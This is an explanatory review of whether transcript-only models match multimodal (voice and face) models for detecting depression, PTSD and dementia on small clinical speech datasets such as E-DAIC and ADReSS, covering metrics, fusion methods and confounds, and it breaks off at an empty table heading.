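# Text-only and multimodal models on small clinical datasets

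## What do these studies predict, and from what data?

Researchers train models to predict depression, dementia and other conditions from recordings of people speaking. On datasets of a few dozen to a few hundred people, a model that uses only the transcript often performs as well as one that also uses the voice and face, and sometimes better. This finding is limited to particular tasks, labels and sample sizes, and it has exceptions.

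Each kind of input is called a modality: the transcript (text), the sound of the voice (audio), or the face and body (video). A unimodal model uses one modality, while a multimodal model uses two or more and combines them into a single prediction in a step called fusion. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019), which describes a competition in detecting depression, lists signs that earlier research had tied to the condition: lower pitch, a narrower pitch range, slower speech, a more downward gaze, and weaker and shorter smiles. A transcript contains none of these signs, so a model with access to audio and video might reasonably be expected to have more useful information.

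### The label

Studies of depression usually predict whether or not a person is depressed. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 129 results for text models, and 100 of them came from this kind of classification. Other studies estimate how severe the depression is.

Both kinds of label often come from the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire. Each of its eight items names a symptom, such as low mood, tiredness or poor sleep, and the person marks how often it was present over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The total runs from 0 to 24, and 10 or more usually counts as depressed. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts, which *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) explains is dropped for ethical reasons. A score of 10 is a screening result that no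 clinician has to confirm. A label based on what people say about their symptoms may also suit text models better than other models.

Even a label this simple can be wrong. E-DAIC is a widely used set of 275 interviews. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (Hassan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports severity bands that put 86 people at 10 or above and 189 below, although its text swaps the two totals. It also lists 20 people who were labelled "negative" even though their score was over the cut-off. They make up nearly a quarter of the depressed group, so a study that used the uncorrected labels had a noticeably different prediction task.

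### From recording to prediction

An E-DAIC interview lasts about sixteen minutes. Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen, asks the participant where they come from and how they like Los Angeles. Later, she may ask how they cope with things or whether they still go to therapy.

The recording must first be transcribed. Hassan and colleagues used Whisper, a speech recogniser that returns short utterances with a start and end time for each, and then had a language model correct mistakes and delete repeats. The times let the researchers cut the sound and face data into the same segments. Many pipelines add diarization, which identifies who is speaking when. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for estimating depression severity, used it to remove the interviewer's turns, leaving 38 to 190 utterances per participant, with a median of 80.

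Speech recognisers make errors, but their error rate on E-DAIC is hard to determine. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) measured a word error rate of 15.3% on participants' speech, using the transcript supplied with the corpus as the reference. According to Ringeval and colleagues, a speech recogniser produced that transcript too.

Each stretch of the interview then becomes a list of numbers.

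- For text, an encoder does the conversion. This is a model pretrained on large amounts of general writing, before it sees any labelled patient, and its output is called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, joined the output of two encoders, which gave 1,792 numbers per turn.
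- For the voice, many studies compute eGeMAPS, a set of 88 measures that speech researchers chose by hand. They cover pitch, loudness, the balance of frequencies, and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds. The alternative is a speech encoder such as wav2vec, which learns its own measures from large collections of recorded speech.
- For the face, a program called OpenFace goes through the video frame by frame. It estimates the strength of 17 facial action units (single movements, such as raising a brow), the direction of gaze and the pose of the head. At 30 frames a second, sixteen minutes come to almost 29,000 rows of figures.

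Most simple classifiers need one row of data per person, so researchers pool each measure over the interview. They average it, often adding its standard deviation, or keep only its highest value. Pooling is crude because, for example, a long silence before one particular answer barely changes an average. SIGMA instead keeps the utterances in order and passes them to a recurrent network, which processes them one by one and builds up a summary. In both approaches, the last component is a classifier or regression model, which can be anything from logistic regression to a small neural network. It learns how the numbers relate to the labels in the training participants' data, then returns a probability of depression or an estimated PHQ-8 total for a new person.

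Modalities can be fused before or after the classifier. In early fusion, one classifier receives the features of all modalities together. The simple version concatenates them, so 1,792 text features and 88 voice features become one vector of 1,880. SIGMA uses a more elaborate version that adjusts each modality's representation to the other two before merging them. In late fusion, each modality has its own classifier, and only the predictions are combined. Ringeval and colleagues averaged the scores, while Hassan and colleagues trained a further classifier on the predictions.

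Late fusion can leave a single model's predictions unchanged. For the 2016 competition, Valstar and colleagues built a baseline that classified a person as depressed only if the audio and video models both did. The audio model flagged everyone the video model flagged, so the combination gave the same predictions as the video model alone, with the same F1 of 0.583 for the depressed class on the test set.

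### Reading the scores

Ishikawa and Duke tested a model on all 275 people in E-DAIC, holding out each person in turn and training on the others. The model used the transcript with its timings and a probability of depression that a large language model had estimated from the dialogue.

| | Predicted depressed | Predicted not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed (86 people) | 54 | 32 |
| Not depressed (189 people) | 34 | 155 |

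The model was right about 209 people, or 76%. That sounds better than it is, since calling everybody "not depressed" would already score 69%.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, here 54 of 88, or 0.61. Recall is the share of depressed people the model finds, here 54 of 86, or 0.63. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0.62. The same calculation for the "not depressed" class gives 0.82, and averaging the two F1 scores gives a macro-F1 of 0.72. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would give a macro-F1 of 0.41. The same predictions can therefore be reported as an F1 of 0.62 or 0.72, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which F1 each one uses.

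AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. E-DAIC has 86 times 189, or 16,254, such pairs, and the model's AUROC of 0.768 means it ordered about 12,500 of them correctly. The two measures can rank models differently. The language model's probability alone had a higher AUROC, 0.825, but a lower macro-F1, 0.686.

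Studies that predict the PHQ-8 total often report the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(p, t)}{\mathrm{var}(p) + \mathrm{var}(t) + (\bar{p} - \bar{t})^2}$$

p stands for the predicted scores and t for the true ones. The covariance, cov, measures how much the two rise and fall together, var is the variance of each, and a bar marks a mean. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a model that predicts the same score for everyone gets 0. If a model ranks people well but scores them all five points too high, the shift lowers its result. Studies usually also report the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical size of error in questionnaire points that gives more weight to large errors.

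### The corpora

Five collections of interviews recur in these studies. The figures for the first three below are from Watawana and colleagues. Those for CMDC and MODMA are from the dataset comparison in *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025).

| Corpus | People | Language | Form | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 (107 training, 35 development, 47 test) | English | Virtual interviewer, steered by a person | PHQ-8 |
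| E-DAIC | 275 (163 training, 56 development, 56 test) | English | Virtual interviewer, partly or wholly automatic | PHQ-8 |
| ANDROIDS | 116 (64 depressed, 52 controls) | Italian | Interview with minimal prompting; reading task | Clinical diagnosis |
| CMDC | 78 (26 depressed, 52 controls) | Chinese | Semi-structured interview | Clinical diagnosis and questionnaires |
| MODMA | 53 (24 depressed, 29 controls) | Chinese | Interview, reading, picture description | Clinical diagnosis and PHQ-9 |

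The first two datasets both come from a parent collection called DAIC. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced DAIC, in which people, remote-controlled agents and autonomous agents conduct the interviews. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, meaning that in DAIC-WOZ a person in another room chooses what the agent, Ellie, says from 191 prompts. Some papers, including Chen and colleagues', report 142 people in DAIC-WOZ, which matches the combined size of the training and development sets without the test set.

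E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ, so results on the two datasets are not independent. Its training and development sets mix interviews in which a person controlled the virtual interviewer, Ellie, with interviews in which Ellie ran automatically. All the test interviews were automatic. Ringeval and colleagues thought the automatic interviews were harder to predict from.

Not every corpus includes every modality. MODMA has audio and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but no video. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, so researchers have to generate them before testing a text model on it.

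All of these datasets are tiny by machine learning standards because diagnosis takes experts' time and recordings are hard to share when a face or a voice can identify a patient. For C-MIND, a newer Chinese dataset, Chen and colleagues recruited at one hospital's psychiatric department from December 2022 to April 2025 and ended with 169 participants. Two psychiatrists, each with over ten years' experience, examined every participant face to face. The University of Southern California institute that holds the DAIC-WOZ corpus (USC ICT) limits access to academics and other non-profit researchers because participants' consent covers no one else, according to its download page, *DAIC-WOZ Database*. The *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement* requires publications to protect participants' identity.

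Privacy restrictions also bias the comparison between modalities towards text. The 2016 organisers withheld the raw video for ethical reasons, and users of E-DAIC likewise work from face features that someone else extracted. Since researchers get the full transcript but only these features of the face, a weak result for video on these corpora partly reflects the features used.

Because researchers have few datasets to choose from, many use the same one, DAIC. Fisher and colleagues found that 73 of their 129 results, or 57%, used DAIC or a dataset derived from it; Ishikawa and Duke cite the 2026 journal version of the review with 73 of 131. DAIC-WOZ is also the most commonly used dataset in speech research, according to the 2024 meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*. Dozens of papers therefore describe the same few hundred Americans, so their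 agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The official E-DAIC test set has only 56 people, so chance alone can produce gaps of several points between scores.

### Three different comparisons

Whether text-only or multimodal models do better in an experiment can depend on which models are compared, as SIGMA's results on the E-DAIC test set show.

Text predicted far better than audio or video alone in Tang and colleagues' study, with a CCC of 0.746 for the transcript, 0.002 for the voice and 0.016 for the face. The near-zero scores reflect how little this system could get from voices and faces, and may not hold for other systems, since the same paper lists an earlier one that reached 0.584 using only audio and video. Hassan and colleagues also found a smaller gap. Their best text model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) of 89%, compared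 with 85.7% for their best audio model and 71.4% for their best video model.

Judging whether voice and face are worth adding requires comparing text alone with fusion of all three modalities. An input that predicts poorly alone might still correct some of the transcript's mistakes if it carries complementary information, meaning information about the label that the transcript lacks. SIGMA performed about equally well with text alone and with fusion. Fusion scored 0.762, which is 0.016 above text, but retraining the same model from a different random start changed the score by more than that, with a standard deviation of up to 0.039. Text had the lower RMSE, at 4.08 points compared with 4.13 for fusion.

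Fusion can also be compared with the weakest single modality. Here it scores 0.762 against 0.002, but this huge improvement is almost no evidence of what fusion adds, because any system with the transcript among its inputs would show it. The same problem occurs without text. In Ringeval and colleagues' audio-and-video baseline, fusion had a test CCC of 0.111 against 0.019 for facial action units, yet one set of face features from a pretrained image network scored 0.120 by itself.

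In other experiments, fusion scored higher than text alone. *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.564 for text, 0.720 with audio added and 0.789 with video as well. The gain is large, but the text score was low, and the added inputs may not be the only reason for the gain. The text score comes from Qwen2-7B, a general language model, while the multimodal system was built from an audio language model. *TRI-DEP* (2025) combined speech, text and EEG. Speech scored slightly higher than text, and late fusion of all three did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.864, but none of the pairwise differences was statistically significant.

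## How often does text alone match or beat fusion in mental health interviews?

In most studies of mental health interviews, text alone comes close to fusion but does not beat the best combination in the same paper. Fusion tends to add little when the text model is strong. It adds the most in studies with weak text models, but those studies also used a different, smaller corpus, so it is hard to tell why fusion helped more.

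### Small gains on E-DAIC

*Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2024) estimated PHQ-8 totals on E-DAIC, using the official split. Whisper transcribed each interview, and GPT-3.5 summarised what the transcript revealed about the person's mental health. Another language model, tuned on Reddit posts about depression, turned the summary into three probabilities, one each for no depression, moderate depression and severe depression. GPT-3.5 also answered eleven questions about each interview, such as whether the person had trouble sleeping. These fourteen numbers went into a support vector regression, which works fairly well on small datasets.

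The researchers used a recurrent network to process OpenFace's facial measures. To fuse the two modalities, they compressed the network's output to 10 numbers and combined them with the 14 from the text. They then kept the 10 of these 24 numbers that were most closely related to the PHQ-8 score in the training data, and nine of those 10 came from the text.

The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimated and the true score in questionnaire points.

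| Input | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.17 | 4.22 |
| Face | 4.74 | 4.22 |
| Text and face | 3.31 | 4.16 |
| Text, clear recordings only | 2.85 | 3.86 |
| Text and face, clear recordings only | 3.01 | 3.76 |

The lowest error, 2.85, is highlighted in the abstract and came from text alone, but it was measured on only part of the development set. Sadeghi and colleagues used a program to rate the sound quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and dropped every interview below 2.5. The model did not receive these ratings as input. The filter removed 21 of the 56 development interviews and 31 of the 56 test interviews, leaving 35 and 25 people. The improvement from 3.17 to 2.85 may come partly from better transcripts and partly from testing on a different group of people.

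Adding the face made the estimates slightly worse on the development set and slightly better on the test set, where the face alone had the same error as the text alone. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that this is because people may have given less detailed answers to the automated Ellie in the test interviews than to the version controlled by a person. Model selection may also have contributed, since the researchers used test-set error to pick their prompts and reported the set of face features that did best on the test set.

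In the main experiment, they tuned the fusion model's settings but kept the text model's fixed. They also ran a stricter comparison, tuning both models in the same way on the 219 people in the training and development sets. Text alone then had a test error of 4.52 and fusion 4.22, a gain of 0.30 points, compared with 0.06 in the main experiment. The study is better evidence for a small benefit from facial data than for no benefit.

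Hassan and colleagues compared many more ways of combining modalities on the same corpus. They used an OpenAI embedding model for the transcript, Whisper's encoder for the sound and OpenFace's measures for the face. Their best systems cut each interview into overlapping groups of utterances. The overlap should not have caused subject leakage, where clips of one person end up in both the training and the test data. Each interview was a single sample with a single label, and its groups of utterances were steps within that sample, so they all stayed on the same side of the split.

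They predicted depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) using fourteen fusion set-ups that combined only their own text, voice and face models. For depression, twelve of the fourteen scored below the best text model, which had a balanced accuracy of 89.0%. For PTSD, ten scored below the best text model's 90.5%. A network trained from scratch on all three modalities together reached 78.1% for depression, about eleven points below the best text model.

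Late fusion of the three models' yes-or-no predictions did best, with 92.4% for depression and 96.2% for PTSD. For depression, fusion was right about only one to three more people than the text model. The test set has 56 participants, 21 of them depressed, so a balanced accuracy of 92.4% means 52 correct predictions, while the text model's 89.0% means either 49 or 51. Adding the prediction of a separate large language model raised the total to 53, but that model also worked from the transcript, so this improvement is not evidence that voice or face helps.

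The researchers compared input formats and networks by their scores on the test set, so the best text model and the best fusion model would probably both score lower on new people.

Tang and colleagues found an even smaller gain with SIGMA, and they tested whether it came from the voice and face. In the trained fusion model's inputs, they swapped one modality between participants, so that a person's transcript might be paired with somebody else's voice. If the model relies on the voice, swapping it should change the predictions. Swapping the voices changed none of the predicted totals, swapping the faces changed 5%, and swapping the transcripts changed more than 80%.

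In practice, the fusion model behaved like a text model, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.995 with those of the text-only version. Part of this agreement comes from the training, because each fusion model started from the finished text model and kept that part frozen. Tang and colleagues think the second round of training may explain the small gain better than any information from the voice or face. Their result applies to the features they used, which summarise the sound and the face once per utterance. A system that worked from the raw audio might find more useful information.

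Tang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt some of the scores other researchers have published for voice or face alone. Interviews differ in length, so software fills the shorter ones with zeros until all have the same number of steps. A recurrent network that also processes the zeros can use the interview's length in its prediction. On E-DAIC, a simple model given only the number of utterances reaches a CCC of 0.141 on the test set, so length alone is mildly informative. When Tang and colleagues let their voice-only and face-only models process the zeros, the scores rose from almost nothing to about 0.2.

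### Larger gains on DAIC-WOZ

Fusion has done much better in some studies of DAIC-WOZ, the older and smaller corpus. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) used wav2vec for the voice and BERT, an early pretrained language model, for the text. A third model, built from decision trees, used a table of computed measures. Late fusion took a weighted average of the three outputs.

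| Input | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Text | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Table of measures | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Voice and text | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Voice and table | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Text and table | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Weber and colleagues report that fusion improved macro-F1 by 0.31, but this is the gain over voice, their weakest input. The gain over text, their strongest, is 0.16, which is still large. Of the 550 entries in the table of measures, 543 describe the sound and seven describe the text, so the table is not really a third modality. Voice and table together scored 0.72 without the text model, which suggests that a combination of sound features can beat a transcript.

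Fourteen of the 47 test participants were depressed. The published precision and recall imply that the text model found seven of them and wrongly flagged ten other people. The fusion model found eight and wrongly flagged three, so its advantage was mostly fewer false alarms. It found all seven depressed men but only one of the seven depressed women, which the researchers link to pitch differences between men's and women's voices.

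On its own, the voice model ranked people slightly worse than chance, yet adding it to the text model raised macro-F1 from 0.59 to 0.73. The voice model may have corrected some of the text model's mistakes, but with only fourteen depressed people, the gain could also be partly luck.

The text model was also limited because it could take in at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly 1,000 characters of English, while the median transcript had about 14,000 characters. Adding voice might have helped less if the text model could have used the whole interview.

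In *It Hears, It Sees too*, the text model scored well below the face and voice models, which had F1 scores of 0.668 and 0.694 on the 35-person development set. Fusing all three raised F1 to 0.789, and voting over excerpts of 30, 75 and 120 seconds raised it further to 0.844.

Development-set results may not carry over to new data, because researchers often adjust their systems while looking at those results. Weber and colleagues mention an earlier multimodal system whose F1 fell from 0.96 on the development set to 0.67 on the test set. The fusion model in *It Hears, It Sees too* held up far better, with an F1 of 0.825 on the 47 test participants. The only text model listed for comparison on that test set scored 0.68, but it came from another group and used an older kind of word embedding.

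The same study also lists results from earlier work that gave language models a compact description of how the speaker sounded. This raised F1 from 0.636 to 0.695 for a model with 13 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.578 to 0.545 for the 7-billion version.

Better handling of the transcript can improve results as much as adding a new modality. In *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), a Chinese version of BERT predicted suicide risk from transcribed speech with 57% accuracy on the development set. When GPT-4o first extracted the details relevant to suicide risk, accuracy rose to 73%. On E-DAIC, Sadeghi and colleagues reduced their text model's test error from 4.91 to 4.22 by using GPT-3.5's summaries, a far bigger change than adding facial data made. A fusion gain measured against a poorly prepared transcript may therefore disappear once the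 text model improves.

### The results side by side

The next table leaves out the fusion systems that added a separate language model's prediction or voted over several excerpts, because the text-only models did neither.

| Study and task | Measure | Text alone | Best other single input | Best fusion | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues, depression severity | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 4.22 | 4.22 (face) | 4.16 | 56 |
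| Sadeghi and colleagues, clear recordings only | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 3.86 | – | 3.76 | 25 |
| Hassan and colleagues, depression | Balanced accuracy | 89.0% | 85.7% (voice) | 92.4% | 56 |
| Hassan and colleagues, PTSD | Balanced accuracy | 90.5% | 85.7% (voice) | 96.2% | 56 |
| Tang and colleagues, depression severity | CCC | 0.746 | 0.016 (face) | 0.766 (text and voice) | 56 |
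| Weber and colleagues, depression | Macro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.58 (table of measures) | 0.75 | 47 |
| *It Hears, It Sees too*, depression | F1 | 0.564 | 0.694 (voice) | 0.789 | 35 (development set) |

Fusion is ahead in every row, so on these figures the claim that text alone beats fusion is wrong if "fusion" means the best combination tried. The claim holds up better for a typical combination, because most of the combinations Hassan and colleagues tested scored below text alone. The order can also change with the measure, as it did for SIGMA's RMSE.

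Results on E-DAIC give good support to the claim that text roughly matches fusion for depression. Fusion's gains over text there are at most a tenth of a questionnaire point in Sadeghi and colleagues' main experiment, 0.02 in concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), and one to three people out of 56. The two DAIC-WOZ studies do not support the claim.

The results in the table could mean that voice and face mostly make up for weak text models. But all the strong text models used E-DAIC and both weak ones used DAIC-WOZ, so the difference could also come from the interviews or from how each group processed the audio. A fair test would run the same strong text model on both corpora, with and without the other modalities.

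Fusion improved on a strong text model in *DepressionAgent* (2026), which tested a system on D-Vlog, a collection of video blogs. Adding voice and face to text raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.4%, removing about a quarter of the errors. People talking to their own camera may show more in their faces and voices than people answering a virtual interviewer, though the study does not test this.

All the interviews in the table come from DAIC. Results on other datasets can differ sharply. On the Chinese dataset C-MIND, text performed worst of the three modalities.

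### Does the published record favour fusion?

The wider literature favors fusion much more clearly. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* (Khoo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 studies published between January 2015 and August 2023. Most found that combining modalities worked better than using a single one. The reviewers noted one exception, in which text did well alone and adding voice and face made the results slightly worse.

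The rules for including studies account for some of this. Khoo and colleagues excluded unpublished work and studies that used a single modality or focused on one. If researchers tried fusion, saw no benefit and wrote a paper about their text model, the review would probably have missed it. Not all 184 studies compared a transcript with fusion, since only 82 used audio or video recordings and the rest relied on sources such as social media, phones and wearable devices. The search ended before the studies in the table above came out, so it missed most of the work with recent language models.

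Text was often the strongest single modality in the reviewed studies that compared them. Several studies of depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts found the transcript more informative than the voice or face. Other studies found the reverse, including one whose recordings lasted less than ten seconds and so contained few words for a text model to use.

In some multimodal studies, the text input is not a transcript. The first Multimodal Personality-Aware Depression Detection Challenge, held in 2025, gave entrants recordings of an older and a younger group. Its text input was an embedding of a short description of each participant, covering personality scores and facts such as age or financial stress. *Exploring Machine Learning and Language Models for Multimodal Depression Detection* (Si, Delaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to this challenge, so its results cannot show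 how a transcript compares with fusion.

In these results, the value of an extra input depends on the model. Adding the description to the organisers' baseline raised its macro-F1 for the older group from 70.9% to 79.1% with features from one-second windows. Si and colleagues tried adding it to a model built from decision trees, saw no improvement and left it out. With voice and face alone, that model reached 91.9% on five-second windows, the best result for the older group on the two-class task.

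The challenge's test labels were not yet available, so Si and colleagues held out a tenth of the training participants, keeping each person's recordings together. The held-out set had eight or nine people per group. Their best score for the younger group, 95.83%, would result from one mistake in 24 recordings, or eight people with three recordings each.

Publication habits probably add to fusion's reported advantage. A new way of combining modalities is a more natural subject for a paper than the finding that the extra modalities were unnecessary. Tang and colleagues list 20 earlier systems for estimating depression severity on E-DAIC, all multimodal. Their own text-only model beat all 20 on every measure the earlier papers reported, with a CCC of 0.746 against at most 0.68, but their abstract gives only the score for fusion. Weber and colleagues measure their gain against the weakest input,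 which has a similar effect.

This evidence is indirect, and some pressures favor text-only models instead. Sadeghi and colleagues' abstract presents text-only models as robust and effective, although fusion had the lower error on their test set. Researchers who study only text also cannot discover whether adding voice would have helped. Researchers would have to commit to publishing both the text-only and fusion scores before knowing which was higher to measure the bias properly.

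### PTSD, suicide risk and anxiety

There is much less work on conditions other than depression. Khoo and colleagues' review covers four studies of anxiety that used audio or video recordings, three of suicidal intent and two of PTSD.

Results for PTSD are mixed. Hassan and colleagues' gain from fusion, from 90.5% to 96.2%, is the largest in the table for any task on E-DAIC. They took the label from a self-report checklist on which 87 of the 275 participants scored above the cut-off. When they predicted severity in three bands instead, late fusion was almost no better than text, with a mean error of 0.25 bands against 0.26. In *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (2025), removing the transcript was the only change of modality that clearly worsened results. In *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024), prompted language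 models rated PTSD severity best from text alone.

*Is It PTSD or the Production?* (2026) examines online videos of people with and without PTSD. A classifier that used only the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with about 0.89 for one that used the interviewee's voice. Fusing the two did not improve on text alone. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.71, which means the information in the voice was mostly in the transcript already. The voice did add some information, since it still distinguished people with PTSD from those without, with an AUROC of 0.662, after the researchers statistically removed the text model's prediction.

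PTSD was unusually easy to detect from text in these videos. The words "veterans" and "therapy" were among the strongest indicators of PTSD, while "favorite" and "essentials", which are typical of lifestyle videos, indicated the comparison group. The researchers deleted words such as "PTSD" and "trauma" and retrained the classifier, but its AUROC stayed at 0.927. The general topic of the videos was probably enough to classify many of them. That advantage would be smaller in clinical interviews, where everybody answers similar questions.

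Research on suicide risk has mostly started with the voice and tested what other information adds to it. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) reviews 29 studies that tested classifiers, 21 of which included a model that used sound alone. Adding other information often helped. In one study, adding linguistic features raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.80. In another, adding patient records, including earlier suicide attempts and access to firearms, raised accuracy from 66.2% to 94.4%. These comparisons show that words and medical history can improve a voice model, but not whether the voice would improve a model that already had the words.

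## Does text also lead in speech tests for dementia?

When people describe a picture in English, their words usually predict dementia better than the sound of their voice, and adding the voice improves accuracy by only a few percentage points. However, many "text-only" models also receive pause lengths, which come from the audio. Recordings of patients and healthy people can also differ in background noise, so a voice model may detect the recording conditions instead of the disease. Text has no clear lead over voice in detecting mild impairment.

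### Describing a picture

Most studies use the Cookie Theft picture from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a set of tests for language disorders. In the picture, a boy on a tipping stool takes cookies from a jar while a woman dries dishes and the sink beside her overflows. The participant describes everything they see, which typically takes about a minute.

Everyone describes the same scene, so researchers know what a full description should include. A person with Alzheimer's disease might mention the boy but leave out the overflowing sink, or say "she's doing that thing there" instead of "the woman is drying a plate". *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the early signs in speech: pauses, trouble finding words, repetition, a narrower vocabulary, vague expressions and misused pronouns. Apart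 from the pauses, most of these signs are visible in an ordinary transcript.

Patients also say less in more time. *LLMCARE* (Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025) describes training data in which patients averaged 83 words in recordings of 87 seconds, while healthy participants averaged 114 words in 69 seconds. Patients therefore said about 57 words per minute of recording, and healthy participants about 100. A plain transcript shows how many words a person said but not how long they took.

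### ADReSS and ADReSSo

Nearly all the English results come from one collection, the Pitt corpus, which the University of Pittsburgh recorded between 1983 and 1988, according to *Beyond surface form* (2025). Some people returned for several visits, so the corpus has more recordings than participants. Two competitions later built smaller datasets from it, with one recording per person and groups matched for age and sex. The counts below come from *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Suresh Chandra and colleagues, 2026).

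| Dataset | Recordings | Alzheimer's / healthy | Sound | Transcripts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 552 | 309 / 243 | Original and noise-reduced versions | Manual |
| ADReSS (2020) | 156 | 78 / 78 | Noise-reduced | Manual |
| ADReSSo (2021) | 237 | 122 / 115 | Noise-reduced | None |

In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) gave entrants to the ADReSS challenge data from 108 people for training and kept data from another 48 for testing. For their voice baseline, they computed thousands of acoustic measures for each stretch of speech, classified each stretch separately and took a majority vote to classify each person. Their text baseline used 34 language measures, such as utterance length and the share of each part of speech.

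ADReSSo was harder because entrants received only audio. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) used Google's speech recogniser to transcribe the audio for its text baseline. It also tested late fusion, which the 2020 baselines had not included.

| Organisers' baseline, test accuracy | People tested | Voice | Text | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS | 48 | 62.5% | 75.0% | – |
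| ADReSSo | 71 | 64.8% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

The text model classified six more people correctly than the voice model in the first competition and nine more in the second. The fusion model classified one more person correctly than the text model. The size of text's lead also depends on the classifier. In the 2020 tests, the most accurate voice model scored 72.9% and the most accurate text model 79.2%, a difference of only three people. However, the organisers had chosen their baselines before looking at test scores.

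In the ADReSSo baselines, text led voice by about the same margin with automatic transcripts as it had with manual ones. This does not support the suggestion in *The INESC-ID Multi-Modal System for the ADReSS 2020 Challenge* that voice might matter more once text models had to rely on error-prone automatic transcripts.

On the ADReSSo training data, however, voice did better than text. In cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold out some of the training participants for testing, a decision tree using voice scored 78.9%, compared with at most 75.9% for text. On the test set, the same kind of voice model scored only 60.6%. The organisers attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned details of the training recordings that did not carry over to new ones.

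### Pauses written into the transcript

Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2021) describe the best ADReSS entry in *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*. They fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT and ERNIE on transcripts that included pauses, and correctly classified 43 of the 48 people in the test set (89.6%).

A later paper, *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024), uses punctuation to represent pauses in the transcript. A forced aligner, which matches each word of the transcript to its place in the recording, gives the length of every gap between words. The system deletes the existing punctuation, then inserts one mark for pauses under half a second, another for pauses of up to two seconds, and an ellipsis for anything longer. If the middle mark is a full stop, a silence of 1.4 seconds after "boy" produces "the boy. is stealing cookies".

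Punctuation is convenient because pretrained language models have already learned it from large amounts of text, so they do not have to learn a new symbol from a hundred patients. The drawback is that they also associate a full stop with the end of a sentence.

Some systems added other information as well as pauses. *Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2021) counted "uh" and "um", and used the speech recogniser's confidence in each word as a rough measure of pronunciation. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition Using Acoustic, Lexical, Disfluency and Speech Pause Features* (2021) reports that models with pauses, disfluencies and word probabilities did better than models that used only words. Pause information also improved BERT's results on both ADReSS and ADReSSo in *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models* (2025).

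These additions blur the line between text and audio. A typist can write down an "um", but the length of a silence has to be measured from the recording. A model that receives pause lengths is therefore using part of the audio, even if the paper calls it text-only. Its text score already includes whatever timing contributes, so fusion appears to add less.

The timing of speech may help detect dementia even without the words. In the 2020 baselines, thirteen simple measures of speech and pause length gave the highest cross-validation accuracy of any voice features, at 66.7%. But the same type of classifier scored only 56.2% on the test set, so the evidence is weak.

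### Text as the anchor: LAPE

In *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that text-only models often outperform speech-only ones. They designed their system, LAPE, around that difference.

LAPE adds markers for pauses and drawn-out words to the transcript. Each silence longer than half a second gets one to three pause markers, depending on its length. To find drawn-out words, such as "boooooy", LAPE compares each word's duration with the duration expected for its number of syllables. A one-syllable word is expected to take about 260 milliseconds, and LAPE marks it if it takes over 200 milliseconds longer. The markers are separate symbols, so the model cannot confuse them with punctuation.

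A large language model turns the marked transcript into an embedding. Three sets of speech features supplement it: embeddings of the sound at each word and pause from Whisper's encoder, an embedding of the whole recording, and the eGeMAPS measures. A small network scales each set of speech features to between 50% and 150% of its starting strength. The text features keep their full strength, which is what Wei and colleagues mean by using text as the anchor.

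The table gives their accuracy when they held out one person at a time and trained on the rest.

| Input | ADReSS (108 people) | ADReSSo (166 people) |
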